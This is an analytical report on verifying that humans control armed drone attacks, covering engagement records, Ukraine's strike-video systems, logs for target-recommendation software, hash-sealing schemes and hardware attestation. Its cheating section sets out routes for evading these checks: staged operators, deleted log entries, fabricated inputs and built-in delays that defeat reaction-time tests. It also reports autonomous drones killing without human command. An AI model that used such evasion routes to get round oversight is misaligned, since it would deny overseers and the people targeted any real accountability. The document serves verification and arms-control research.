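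Some gaps in the records are more serious than others. A missing certificate for a pilot with ten years' service probably means poor filing. If the command log is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether a person ordered an attack or the drone started it. A rule should therefore state which gaps count as breaches. The no-fly-zone test for civilian drones did this for inconclusive flight logs.

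The records also need shared identifiers. An auditor could have three complete files and still be unable to show that they concern the same attack if headquarters approves "target 41", the control station logs "mission 0912" and the drone labels its file only with its serial number.

### What an engagement record contains

The most specific list for the moment of attack comes from two physicists who wanted to verify a treaty against autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that the control station store:

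- the video and other data that the console presented to the operator
- a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console
- the commands as the console received them
- codes for the identities of the accountable operator and the accountable commander

The codes could be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. A device on the drone would separately record the time of a missile launch or other attack. The state would keep all this data and give inspectors only a hash of it, so that they could detect later changes to the data.

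The camera on the operator's hands is useful because a command log shows only that the console received an order to fire, and software could have produced the same entry. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim for a trail that is hard to forge. The keys have a similar weakness, since a crew could leave one in the console through a change of shift.

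The period the record covers also matters. In the 2013 version, the record runs from just before the operator selects the target to the command to attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) extends it to shortly after the command. If a laser-guided missile flies for 25 seconds and a bus pulls up beside the target after ten, the operator may still be able to steer the missile away. An auditor would need the video up to impact to find out whether the operator tried. Even the longer version omits the hours a crew may have spent watching the target before selecting it.

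To cover the requirements in the table, the list should also include the status of the radio link and the software version. It may also need to include both the camera's original image and the screen image with any labels added by software, such as a box marked "vehicle". Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and an auditor would need both images to check that.

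### Large drones with ground stations

Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. American accident reports make this plausible for large drones, although they cover crashes rather than strikes.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs, almost second by second, the last 33 seconds of a Reaper drone flight that ended in a crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023. The drone touched down at 02:02:11, and the pilot pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds later, the ground station lost its uplink, the radio link that carries commands to the aircraft. In response, the drone's software applied full power, and the drone took off again. When the uplink returned at 02:02:29, the drone reduced power to match the throttle lever, which was still at idle. It stalled and hit the runway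 at 02:02:44.

For those 15 seconds without an uplink, the pilot's lever was at idle while the engine was at full power, so an auditor with only the record of the pilot's controls would conclude that the engine was idling. The same problem would arise if the console logged a stop command as sent but the drone never received it. The investigators also used the ground station's recordings to establish that the crew had noticed the drone going around but had not realised that its lost-link software was flying it. Such recordings can therefore give some evidence of what a crew understood.

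The two directions of the link need separate logs. A U.S. Air Force investigation of the loss of an MQ-1B Predator, an older armed drone, found that the crew had regained the link that carried commands to the aircraft but not the one that returned data from it. The crew believed that both links were down and that the drone was flying its emergency mission, but it was responding to a throttle set to idle and descended until it hit the ground. A single "link lost" entry would not have shown that commands were reaching the drone.

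Large drones also generate ordinary paperwork. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on another Reaper, lost in August 2025 after a 19-hour mission, draws on the crew's risk forms and qualification documents, and on engine data timed to the second. Two pilots had swapped places for a toilet break, and investigators could not establish from their accounts whether the relief pilot had been briefed on the aircraft. An identity code entered only at the start of a shift would name the wrong pilot after such a swap. At Kanoya, the pilot was also acting as his own operations supervisor because the unit was short of staff. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the crash. But if a rule required both a pilot and a supervisor to approve an attack, a log of job titles would show two approvals even if the same person had given both.

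A drone's video file can hold much of the data about an attack. NATO's motion imagery standard allows the file to include the time, the drone's position and the point on the ground at the centre of the picture. MISB ST 0601, the American metadata standard used with it, also has an optional field for weapon release. If the equipment fills in these fields, an auditor could use one file to determine when and where the drone released a weapon.

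### Small reusable drones

A small quadcopter used to scout or drop grenades often keeps a good record of its flight but a poor record of who was responsible for it. Many commercial models store flight data in the aircraft and video on a memory card, and the controller may keep its own log. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that recovered drones can yield flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Commercial models are easier to examine than military ones because investigators may have reference copies of the commercial software for comparison.

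Units also keep drone video for their own purposes. In September 2024 a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old cyclist, for nearly 300 metres through the Ukrainian city of Kherson and dropped a munition that injured her. Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels posted two videos recorded by the drone, and Human Rights Watch researchers verified them for *Hunted From Above* (2025). The drone's camera could not show who was flying it or whether an officer had approved the attack.

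Ukraine now requires each drone crew to enter the drone type, launch point, route and mission into a module called Mission Control, according to the Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The module is part of Delta, the Ukrainian forces' digital battlefield system, and replaced two paper forms in early 2026. According to Aeronaut.media, it also brings together time stamps, telemetry, loss of signal and the effects of electronic warfare. Although the ministry's announcement describes crews entering data, it also quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the system generates all data automatically. An auditor would need to know which fields crews fill in and which the system generates, because a typed route is the crew's claim, not a measurement like a telemetry track.

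### Drones that destroy their own memory

A first-person-view attack drone usually destroys its stored data when it explodes, so an auditor would have to rely on the data received by the pilot's equipment on the ground. That recording ends at the explosion, or earlier if the drone drops low and loses its link. It can still cover most of what the pilot saw, including the moment the pilot chose a target.

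A preprogrammed drone such as the Shahed may have no operator's view to record. The same may be true of the cheap plywood-and-foam aircraft that The New Voice of Ukraine's *Why Russian drones fly over Kyiv without streaming video* describes. Some later Russian one-way drones do carry cameras and radio links. For a preprogrammed drone, the auditor needs the file loaded before launch and the approval for its coordinates. Both stay on the ground, so they are not lost when the drone explodes.

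One-way drones are hard to audit when tracking software finishes the attack after a person has picked the target, an arrangement that the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes. The pilot's recording shows the target that the person picked, but if the software switches to a different vehicle in the last few seconds, the evidence of the switch is destroyed with the drone. A weapon like the Harpy could leave even less evidence, because it may select its target entirely while out of contact with its operators.

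Altmann suggests that a weapon of this kind send its pre-attack data to the control station immediately, and adds that someone still has to devise the detailed rules. This requires a working link, but jamming is a major reason for giving a drone the ability to finish an attack alone, so the drones whose data matters most will often be unable to send it. A force could at least require the drone to send its software version, its mode and the image of the marked target before the pilot lets it proceed. That would document the pilot's last decision, but not what the drone did afterwards.

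### How records get lost or become unreliable

Jamming interrupts the operator's video and the telemetry, leaving the drone's memory as the only source for the period without contact. It has little effect on training files or signed orders. False satellite signals can corrupt the drone's clock as well as its position. If a drone fires one second after the command but its clock is two seconds behind, the combined log would show the weapon firing one second before the command. An auditor could mistake this for an autonomous attack unless the unit had also recorded the difference between the clocks.

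A large drone can easily store its records. At 5 megabits per second, video from a 19-hour mission takes up about 43 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Small attack drones have much less storage. Many run hobbyist flight software in which logging is optional, and a detailed log can fill their memory chips within minutes.

Storage needs grow when a whole army keeps its video. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If each stream lasted half an hour at 2 megabits per second, a day's video would fill about 34 terabytes. Keeping only two minutes around each of 6,600 hits would take 0.2 terabytes, less than 1% as much. Short clips save storage, but a clip that starts even two minutes before impact may well start after someone has chosen the target.

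Short retention periods can also defeat an audit. Commanders appointed the Kanoya board president nine months after the crash, and the inquiry ended a year after that. Altmann expects that a treaty organisation would ask for original records months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year. A unit that deleted its video after 90 days would have no video to hand over in either situation. A crash gives people an immediate reason to save the recordings, but a strike may go unquestioned until a journalist or a relative of the dead asks about it. Approvals and training files usually last longer because they take up little space and people need them for other purposes.

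Crews in Ukraine change radio frequencies and load modified firmware to keep commercial drones flying, sometimes within days of a new jammer appearing. After such a change, the original test report may no longer describe the drone accurately. The change may also switch off logging or alter what a log entry means. A version number is poor evidence of what is installed, because modified firmware can still show the old number. Maintenance staff would need to save a copy of the software they installed, or at least its hash, and record who installed it and when.

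### Ukraine's strike-video scheme

Ukraine has shown that an army can collect and check evidence of very large numbers of drone strikes. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, units upload video of their hits and earn points to exchange for drones and other equipment. About 95% of Ukraine's drone units use it, according to Fedorov's figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 200,218 confirmed hits in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. These include hits on soldiers, vehicles, shelters and enemy drones. Hits on soldiers alone passed 51,000 in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*.

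Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one example from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), the attack drone films a Russian soldier raising his hands above his head and running before the picture cuts out. A surveillance drone then films his body, which makes up for the missing end of the first video. Analysts in Kyiv told the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that they watch the uploads, decide whether the target was hit or destroyed, and credit a unit.

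The number of strikes is a weak reason not to audit them. If an analyst spent three minutes checking each claimed hit, June's daily average of about 6,700 would take roughly 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An audit of human oversight would need more time per attack, but auditors could examine a random sample.

The checks have weaknesses. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attack already disabled vehicles for extra points. Video can also be faked. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* counted at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 in which it suspected Russian sources had used AI to add soldiers and flags to real footage and claim the capture of villages. Russian channels have alleged that Ukrainian crews upload fake strikes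 to Delta. *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*, by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, found no evidence for the allegation and traced it to a fake Telegram channel. It says Delta has ways of verifying footage but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how well they would catch a forgery.

The larger problem for an audit of human oversight is that the scheme's analysts establish what a drone hit and which unit deserves the credit, not whether a person oversaw the strike. The system also records the drone model, since ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026) reports that manufacturers can see how many hits each product has made. But the fields the ministry has announced for Mission Control do not include who chose the target, who approved it, or whether software suggested it. Delta may hold that information elsewhere, but analysts do not need it to verify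 a hit.

The uploads are also a biased sample of attacks. In October 2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, flew about 151,500 strike missions and reported 64,807 targets hit, according to h.ua's *Жовтень став рекордним для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026). Some targets take several drones, but many missions must have ended in a miss, a lost drone or a decision not to attack. A crew earns no points for turning away when a civilian walks into view, even though video of that decision would be among the best evidence of human judgement. Crews have even less reason to upload an attack on the wrong person. An auditor should start from the full list of missions in Mission Control and ask for video from flights that produced no claim.

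### Why target-recommendation software needs its own log

In a hypothetical but ordinary sequence, software detects a truck in a reconnaissance drone's video at 09:02. An analyst confirms it as military at 09:06, an officer assigns it to a crew at 09:15, and an attack drone takes off at 09:20. The attack drone's log starts at take-off, 18 minutes after the software detected the truck, so even a complete log has no record of how the truck was selected.

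Ukraine already uses software that could start such a sequence. Its Avengers platform searches the video streams in Delta for enemy equipment. The Modern War Institute cites Ukrainian figures that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. It runs in the background, so it can flag a vehicle in a feed that nobody is watching. The 70% figure does not measure how often the software labels a tractor as a military vehicle, an error that could endanger the driver.

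For each recommendation, the log should contain the video frames the software used, the label and confidence score it produced, the model version, and the minimum score required for an alert. It should also record who saw the recommendation, what else was on their screen, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected it. The log needs to include rejections because an auditor can't calculate an analyst's acceptance rate from accepted targets alone. An analyst who accepts 990 of 1,000 recommendations may be working very differently from one who accepts 600.

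The American Senate committee's draft calls for the logic of target selection as well as the data, but a neural network's logic consists of millions of numbers that no auditor can read as reasons. The practical substitute is to keep the exact model and the original frames, so that the auditor can rerun the model on them and check whether it produces the same label. The auditor can then alter a frame, for instance by covering part of a truck, to test what the label depended on.

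Developers must deliberately save old models because the software changes. Ukrainian officials say verified strike data from ePoints is being used to train AI models, according to Euromaidan Press. If developers replace a model every month and delete the previous one, an inquiry a year later would test software that had no part in the strike. If software on the drone or in its control station also makes recommendations, those devices need the same kind of log. Each recommendation's number must then appear in the officer's order and the attack drone's mission file so that the auditor can trace the attack back to the software that first suggested it.

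## Can the records be made proof against later tampering?

An armed force usually holds the records of its own attacks, and months may pass before an auditor asks for them. In that time someone could trim a video, change a timestamp or add an approval that nobody gave. Engineers can make the records tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can tell whether anyone has changed them, but no technique can stop the owner of a file from altering or deleting it.

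Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013, and Altmann restated it in 2024. They intended it for a treaty that bans autonomous weapon systems but permits remotely controlled drones, though an inspector within a single air force could also use it. The scheme seals the records of attacks because, in their view, inspecting the drones beforehand would prove very little.

### Why inspecting a drone in advance proves little

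Arms control inspectors have mostly found and counted weapons of clearly defined types, as *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* points out in a study from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power. Even weapons that look alike usually differ in some physical way. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI systems.

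Gubrud and Altmann wrote that turning a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". An inspector could ask to read the code, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspector found nothing wrong, a crew could load a different version of the code the same evening.

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, proposes that inspectors check that a person controlled each attack, instead of trying to show that a drone lacks an autonomous mode. An attack can leave records, unlike the absence of a mode. The proposal is a response to sceptics who conclude that nobody can verify a ban because autonomy is only software.

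This answer works well for a rule about using weapons but poorly for a rule about possessing them, because a state could keep an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war, attack only under remote command until then, and pass every check. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge the risk of secret preparation, but reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to hide.

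Recent reports from Ukraine weaken that reply, at least for small drones. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the account, which became public only in June 2026. If it is true, the test stayed out of public view for about two years. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In April 2024 Altmann still hoped for a ban before armed forces came to depend on such weapons.

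### The sealing scheme, step by step

The scheme needs an inspecting body, which under a treaty would be a new international organisation. It works as follows:

1. The state registers every remotely operated weapon with the inspecting body. Inspectors check that the drone and its console each have a working sealing device, whose hardware and software designs are open to everyone.
2. During an attack, the console stores the engagement record, including what the operator saw and did. The drone stores its own data separately.
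3. The console's sealing device computes a hash of the engagement record and stores it with the time of the command to attack. The hash and the time together form the use-of-force identifier.
4. The drone's sealing device detects the weapon's release, either by itself or from a signal that the weapon sends. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's data.
5. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends the identifier to the drone over their normal radio link, and the drone's sealing device stores it.
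6. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times from both devices. They can do this on site or download them from a national server. The state keeps the records themselves.
7. Months later, the inspecting body chooses an attack, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the original record. It computes the hash again and compares the result with the one it collected.

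If the two hashes match, the state has handed over exactly the file that the device sealed. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with the Book of Genesis. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns all 39,808 words of the King James text into 64 characters, and changing a single letter would produce a completely different hash. A unit could edit its video, but it has no practical way to make the edited file produce the old hash.

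A thief who stole the inspecting body's database could learn how many attacks a force had ordered and when, because each identifier contains a time as well as a hash. An enemy would find this useful. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The state could reduce the risk by handing over its identifiers later, but it would then have longer to replace a record and its hash together.

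They also want a state to be able to reveal selected details of an attack. A single hash of the whole record doesn't allow this, because a copy with one screen blurred has a different hash. A Merkle tree does. The device splits the record into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To prove that a piece belongs to the record, the state supplies that piece and one hash from each level of the tree, which is ten hashes for a record of 1,024 pieces.

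### An invented engagement

Suppose an operator selects a truck at 14:03:20 and orders the attack at 14:03:41.2. The command travels by satellite, and the drone releases a missile 0.8 seconds later. The console closes the record a few seconds after that, computes the hash and sends the identifier. The first column of times below shows this attack, and the other two show versions that fail a check.

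| Event | Pass | Order reversed | Identifier missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console stamps the command | 14:03:41.2 | 14:03:41.2 | 14:03:41.2 |
| Drone stamps the release | 14:03:42.0 | 14:03:38.9 | 14:03:42.0 |
| Drone stores the identifier | 14:03:48.0 | 14:03:48.0 | Never |

The pass supports the conclusion that the command came early enough to have caused the release, and that the console and drone were in contact a few seconds afterwards. It doesn't prove that the command caused the release. The scheme as published also sets no limit on the time between command and release. An operator could press the button at 14:00, then leave the drone to search for three minutes and choose the truck itself, and the times would still be in the right order. An auditor should therefore set a maximum delay, perhaps two seconds for this drone, and check that the drone hit the target shown in the operator's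 video.

When the order is reversed, the release is recorded 2.3 seconds before the command. If both clocks were right, that command cannot have caused it. The drone may have attacked by itself, with someone pressing the button afterwards to create a record. Or another console may have given the order, the release mechanism may have malfunctioned, or a clock may have been wrong. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so two days without correction could explain the reversal. Inspectors could check for drift by comparing the drone's clock with a reference clock when they download its data. A clock accurate to one part per million would drift by less than a tenth of a second a day.

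If an identifier is missing, the auditor has no evidence that the drone was in contact with the console. The drone may have attacked while cut off from its crew, or jamming may have broken the link in the six seconds between the release and the transmission of the identifier, in which case the attack was proper. One missing identifier is a reason to request the records and the link log. The auditor has a stronger reason to suspect a breach if a unit loses identifiers far more often than neighbouring units that face the same jamming. A release that matches no command from any console is even more serious, because the state has no sealed evidence that a person ordered the attack.

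Much of this ambiguity arises because the identifier reaches the drone after the attack. A stricter design could send a code from the console's sealing device along with the command, and the drone's device would have to store the code before the weapon could fire. But a fault in the sealing device could then block a lawful attack, and commanders would be reluctant to accept that risk.

### How many attacks should an auditor check?

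An auditor can draw attacks at random instead of examining all of them. If a share p of attacks broke the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen attacks include no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one breach, this must be no more than 0.05, so the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

attacks, rounded up. The last column of the table applies each share to a force that makes 200,000 attacks a month, roughly the number of hits that Ukraine confirmed in June 2026.

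| Share of attacks in breach | Attacks to draw | Breaches in a month of 200,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 |

The required sample hardly depends on the total number of attacks, so auditing a very large drone force is more practical than it might seem. An auditor who finds no breach in 299 sampled attacks can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 1%, but a force of this size could still have committed well over a thousand breaches that month.

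The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the records reveal only half of the breaches, the auditor must replace p with p/2, and the sample for a 5% breach rate rises from 59 to 119.

Random sampling fails if attacks are missing from the list. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them in breach, and leaves those 50 off the list. The auditor could read all 950 remaining records and find nothing wrong.

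Inspectors could apply the same arithmetic when testing the sealing devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in every thousand finished units of a proposed security device for AI chips. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised units into production, testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 compromised units, the chance falls to about 10%.

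### How a force could cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to keep an attack out of the scheme. A unit could use an unregistered drone or fly a registered one from a console without a sealing device. Altmann proposes that inspectors visit bases and observe manoeuvres, and that states exchange information about the types of drone they have. He also proposes collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of attacks that the state had not recorded.

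These measures could work for Reapers, which are expensive and need ground stations and runways. They are much less promising for small attack drones. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and no inspecting body could visit every workshop that assembles them. But a treaty could make it a breach to attack with an unregistered drone. An inspector who recovered wreckage without a registered sealing device could then show a breach without proving that the drone had chosen its own target.

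A unit might instead delete an entry from a registered device. Gubrud and Altmann's paper does not explain how inspectors would notice the gap, but a hash chain would help. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone deletes attack 17, the entry for attack 18 no longer matches the one before it. Someone who controls the device could hide the deletion by recalculating every later hash, unless an inspector already holds one of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI software agents, states that hash chains protect entries made before an attacker takes over the system. It also warns against relying on a log's operator when the operator is a party to the dispute, as an air force under audit would be. With monthly collection, a unit would have up to a month to rewrite its most recent entries.

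Sealing cannot detect data that was already false when the device received it. If someone feeds the console an artificial video of a tank or a false satellite position, the hash will still match a year later. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones, lists fabricated telemetry as a threat and recommends checking telemetry against other sources. For an armed drone, an auditor could compare the console's video with the drone's own sealed data. Sealing still makes forgery much harder, because the forger needs convincing false data ready at the time of the attack. An officer who learns the next day that the targeted truck was carrying farm workers is too late to forge the record.

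A staged operator is harder to detect. A state could let software choose the targets and pay someone to sit at the console and press the button each time. The command would come before the release, the identifier would reach the drone, and the camera would show a human hand. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) illustrates the limits of technical logs with a drone that strays into restricted airspace. The log can show whether the pilot steered it there or it turned without a command, but not what the pilot intended. Investigators have to ask the pilot, who may lie, or infer the intent from other witnesses.

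Gubrud and Altmann suggest that treaty rules could require one deliberate action to select a target, when there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. This would prevent some accidental attacks, but an operator who is there only for show could perform both actions. Altmann also suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more independent groups of drones than the available operators could control. A state could defeat the reaction-time test by programming its drones to wait a few seconds, though it would lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

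Shared keys are a more ordinary weakness, because the sealing device can show only which key was in the console. Altmann's 2024 version still requires the identities of the operator and the commander but doesn't mention keys. A fingerprint check at the moment of attack would be stronger evidence of who was there, but it would not show who decided to attack.

The scheme loses one of its main protections when used with one-way drones. In Altmann's variant for them, the control station computes and stores both hashes, including the one for the data the drone sent before its attack. The auditor cannot check the station's records against a second device recovered from the aircraft, so a dishonest crew could fabricate both records.

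Altmann believes the scheme can establish compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". That is plausible for large reusable drones flown from a limited number of ground stations. He has a suggestion for small one-way drones but no worked-out method. He calls for a systematic study of cheating and countermeasures, and for research on how to include automatic close-in defences.

### CSET's alternative: inspect part of the drone

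Mittelsteadt keeps advance inspection but limits it to the subsystems that matter to the rule, which he calls "verification zones". For a rule that a person must order each attack, the verification zone would contain the software and hardware that release the weapon. The remaining subsystems, including the operating system, could stay secret as "quarantine zones", and the inspector would assume that they contain AI.

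The inspector then traces where a command to fire can come from. The drone passes if the command can come only from a human operator through inspected parts, and fails if it can come from a quarantine zone, because AI might be sending it. A short piece of software called a checkpoint could filter commands entering the verification zone. For example, it could accept target coordinates from secret navigation software but reject an order to fire from the same source.

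This accommodates military secrecy better than asking for all the code would. But Mittelsteadt acknowledges that existing drones may have subsystems too closely connected to separate in this way, and that openness could help hackers. The inspection would also have to cover the control station. Otherwise, software there could send the drone a command that appeared to come from a person.

Mittelsteadt describes four further checks:

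| Check | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look for AI chips | Hardware suited to running AI | Ordinary processors may be enough for a small drone |
| Hash the code | Any change since the inspection | A harmless update also changes the hash |
| Compare scrambled copies of the code | Any change, without showing readable code | The best scrambling methods took about a day to break |
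| Measure electromagnetic emissions | Software running differently from before | Ageing circuits, radar and jammers alter the readings |

Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt's caution is more convincing, particularly for simple targets. Israel's Harpy, which was exported in the 1990s before AI chips were on the market, could find and attack radars by itself.

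The last check in the table relies on the faint radiation that a computer emits as it runs. A sensor would learn the normal patterns after an inspection and raise an alarm when they changed. Mittelsteadt cites research, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. That result did not cover hidden autonomous modes, and he calls the drone sensor "theoretical".

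Code hashes are the most useful of these checks to combine with the sealing scheme. If each engagement record included a hash of the software running at the time, an auditor could compare it with the hash of the version testers approved. Forces that update their drones' software every few days would need to update the list of approved versions just as often, or nearly every drone would fail the check.

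### Can a chip vouch for the software?

A code hash is unreliable if the drone's main computer calculates it, because altered software could report the old hash. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a separate security chip hash the software as it loads. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the random number is new each time, the drone cannot replay an old answer.

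*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes security chips and protected areas within processors as widely used to store keys and support remote attestation. Civil drone rules have already called for such hardware. *Privaros* (2020), which presents a privacy framework for delivery drones, describes an Indian scheme that required drones certified at level 1 to have protected hardware to hold their keys, attest to their software and enforce a rule of "no permission, no take-off".

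The Privaros design assumes that attestation covers every computer on the drone, an assumption that matters even more for an armed drone. A crew could leave the approved flight computer untouched and plug in a second computer that recognises targets and sends it steering commands. The security chip would correctly confirm that the flight computer was running approved software, so inspectors would still need to look for the extra hardware.

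*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log produced by an operator's own system to a crew's logbook, which records who authorised an action and why. Hardware attestation adds something closer to an aircraft's flight recorder, which someone other than the crew builds, seals and opens. Attestation gives assurance about the system that wrote the log, but does not make the entries true. A military auditor would similarly need both the signed order and evidence of which software ran.

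*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof onboard recorder that would store all sensor data, with times and sources, and the drone's response to each input. An auditor could learn more from this than from the time of a missile launch. But the recorder would also hold the mission's tasks and act as the drone's command centre, so it would not be independent of the system it records. A fault or hidden change in that unit could affect both the attack and the evidence about it.

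States would also have to trust whoever made the security chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two chips with the same specifications, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then rely on its own chip to expose a hidden weakness in the other bloc's chip. In their proposal, a chip could also enforce a rule, such as requiring a person in the loop, though they call this use in military systems "quite speculative". Open questions include how to write arms control commitments as rules a chip can check, and how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins.

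Research on verifying AI agreements has made more progress with data centres than with weapons. The control regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depends on gathering AI chips in facilities where inspectors and cameras can watch them, but drones are scattered across a front line and many never return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, so controls on large computing centres could miss it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects verification of data centres to be possible within a few years of serious effort, but sees "severe political challenges" to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons.

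### What exists and what remains on paper

Hash functions, time stamps, Merkle trees and security chips are established technology, and researchers have applied several of them to drones. For example, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) cites a design that combines hashing, time stamps and encryption to check the integrity of drone data. But the 2026 survey of small drones found no unified standard for logging telemetry and making it auditable across models. An inspector who worked with several manufacturers would have to learn a different format for each.

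The complete sealing scheme remains a proposal. Its designers called the 2013 version a "conceptual sketch", and in 2024 Altmann listed the sealing devices, their algorithms and their communications as still needing development and testing. CSET's verification zones and radiation sensor are also proposals, as is the use of enforcement chips in military drones.

Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons and considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. He is probably right about the cost for a Reaper. But a first-person-view drone costs a few hundred dollars, so even a cheap security chip and a second radio message would be a noticeable burden, and crews would have to maintain the system under fire.

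He proposes that computer scientists begin with simulations and that states later join hardware trials. One of his models is the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads without revealing their design. States could also start using sealed records before they agree on a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm whether a recording was authentic if someone questioned it.

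## Can a record show that a person really judged the target?

Suppose two operators each receive a proposal to attack a truck, and each presses "approve" twenty seconds later. One has compared the truck with that morning's video and spotted a rocket launcher under its tarpaulin. The other, at the end of a long shift, sees the label "military vehicle" and presses the button, as they have every other time that day. An auditor comparing the two engagement records would find no difference, even though both are complete and true and a sealing device would protect them equally well.

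The operator who looked for the launcher had real control, because the attack depended on what they saw and thought. The tired operator had only nominal control, since the attack would have gone ahead whatever the picture showed. A command log is good evidence that somebody performed the required step, but poor evidence that they understood the situation or could have refused.

### What real control requires

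Several accounts of "meaningful human control" try to define what it requires beyond pressing a button. According to *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022), the operator needs information about the situation and how it may develop, as well as the freedom to interpret the software's output and use their own judgement. In the paper's example, the operator of an unarmed drone on a peacekeeping mission sorts the people in the picture into categories such as "enemy troops, threat". Operators have very little control in this sense if the interface leads them always to follow its output or always to disregard it.

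Other accounts add time and competence. In a letter published in June 2026, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) asked Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for control that fits the cognitive capacity of the people who exercise it. The Political Declaration on military AI calls for training so that personnel understand what a system can and cannot do.

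| Condition | Traces it leaves | What the traces leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Screen contents, files the operator opened | Whether the operator took it in, and whether it was true |
| Time | Interval between proposal and approval, other proposals waiting | What the operator did in the interval |
| Competence | Training files, test results | Whether the operator used the skill that day |
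| Power to refuse | A working stop command, earlier refusals and what followed them | Whether the operator felt free to refuse this time |

The power to refuse is the hardest to document. A tester can show that the stop command works, but a lieutenant may still believe that using it would end their career. If operators in a unit rejected thirty proposals last year and nobody overruled or reprimanded them, refusal was probably a real option. If nobody ever refused, the auditor can't check how the unit treats refusals.

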